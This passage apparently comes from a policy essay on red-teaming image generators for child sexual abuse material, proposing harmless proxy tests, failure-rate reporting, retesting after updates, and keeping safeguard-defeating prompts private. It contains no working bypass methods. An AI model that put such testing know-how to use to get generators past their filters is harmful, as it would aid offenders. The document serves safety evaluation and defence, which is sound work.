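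The hardest item to document is how closely the proxy resembles the target. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns how much AI helps people do harmful things, proposes scoring tasks on several dimensions and publishing how similar they are. Researchers would first have to show that results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks. The paper's example of a minimum standard is that the predictions account for more than a quarter of the variation in new data.

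Researchers could lawfully do part of this for image generators by testing many models on harmless additions, such as glasses, hats and suits of armor, and checking how well a model's result on one predicts its results on the others. Poor predictions would be a strong reason to distrust any of these tests as a guide to CSAM. It would be encouraging if the predictions were good, but researchers would still need direct tests to establish whether they extend to CSAM.

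A developer who followed these rules might report that version 2.1 of a model, unmodified and with its filters off, produced no picture of a child wearing glasses in 2,000 attempts, each with a prompt drawn at random from a list of 400. The rate for that list is therefore below about 0.15 percent. The report might add that an unfiltered version of the same model produced such pictures in most attempts, that the testers did not try fine-tuning, and that the proxy is probably easier than the target. Readers who disagreed about which is easier could redo the inference with their own assumptions.

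The tester should also state in the report what would make its findings out of date. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend new red teaming whenever an update measurably increases a model's abilities in areas connected to producing CSAM. Testers should also retest the service when its filters change, even if the model stays the same.

Details such as the prompts or settings that defeated a safeguard should not be public, because they would help offenders as well as testers who want to repeat the work. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to publication for information that could alert malicious actors. According to Mai and colleagues, computer security researchers usually notify whoever can fix a flaw privately and publish later. That works less well for abuse imagery, because no central body coordinates reports of AI misuse and some of the services profit from the abilities researchers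 find. A tester can still publish the counts and a general description of the methods, and give the successful prompts only to the developer and vetted reviewers.
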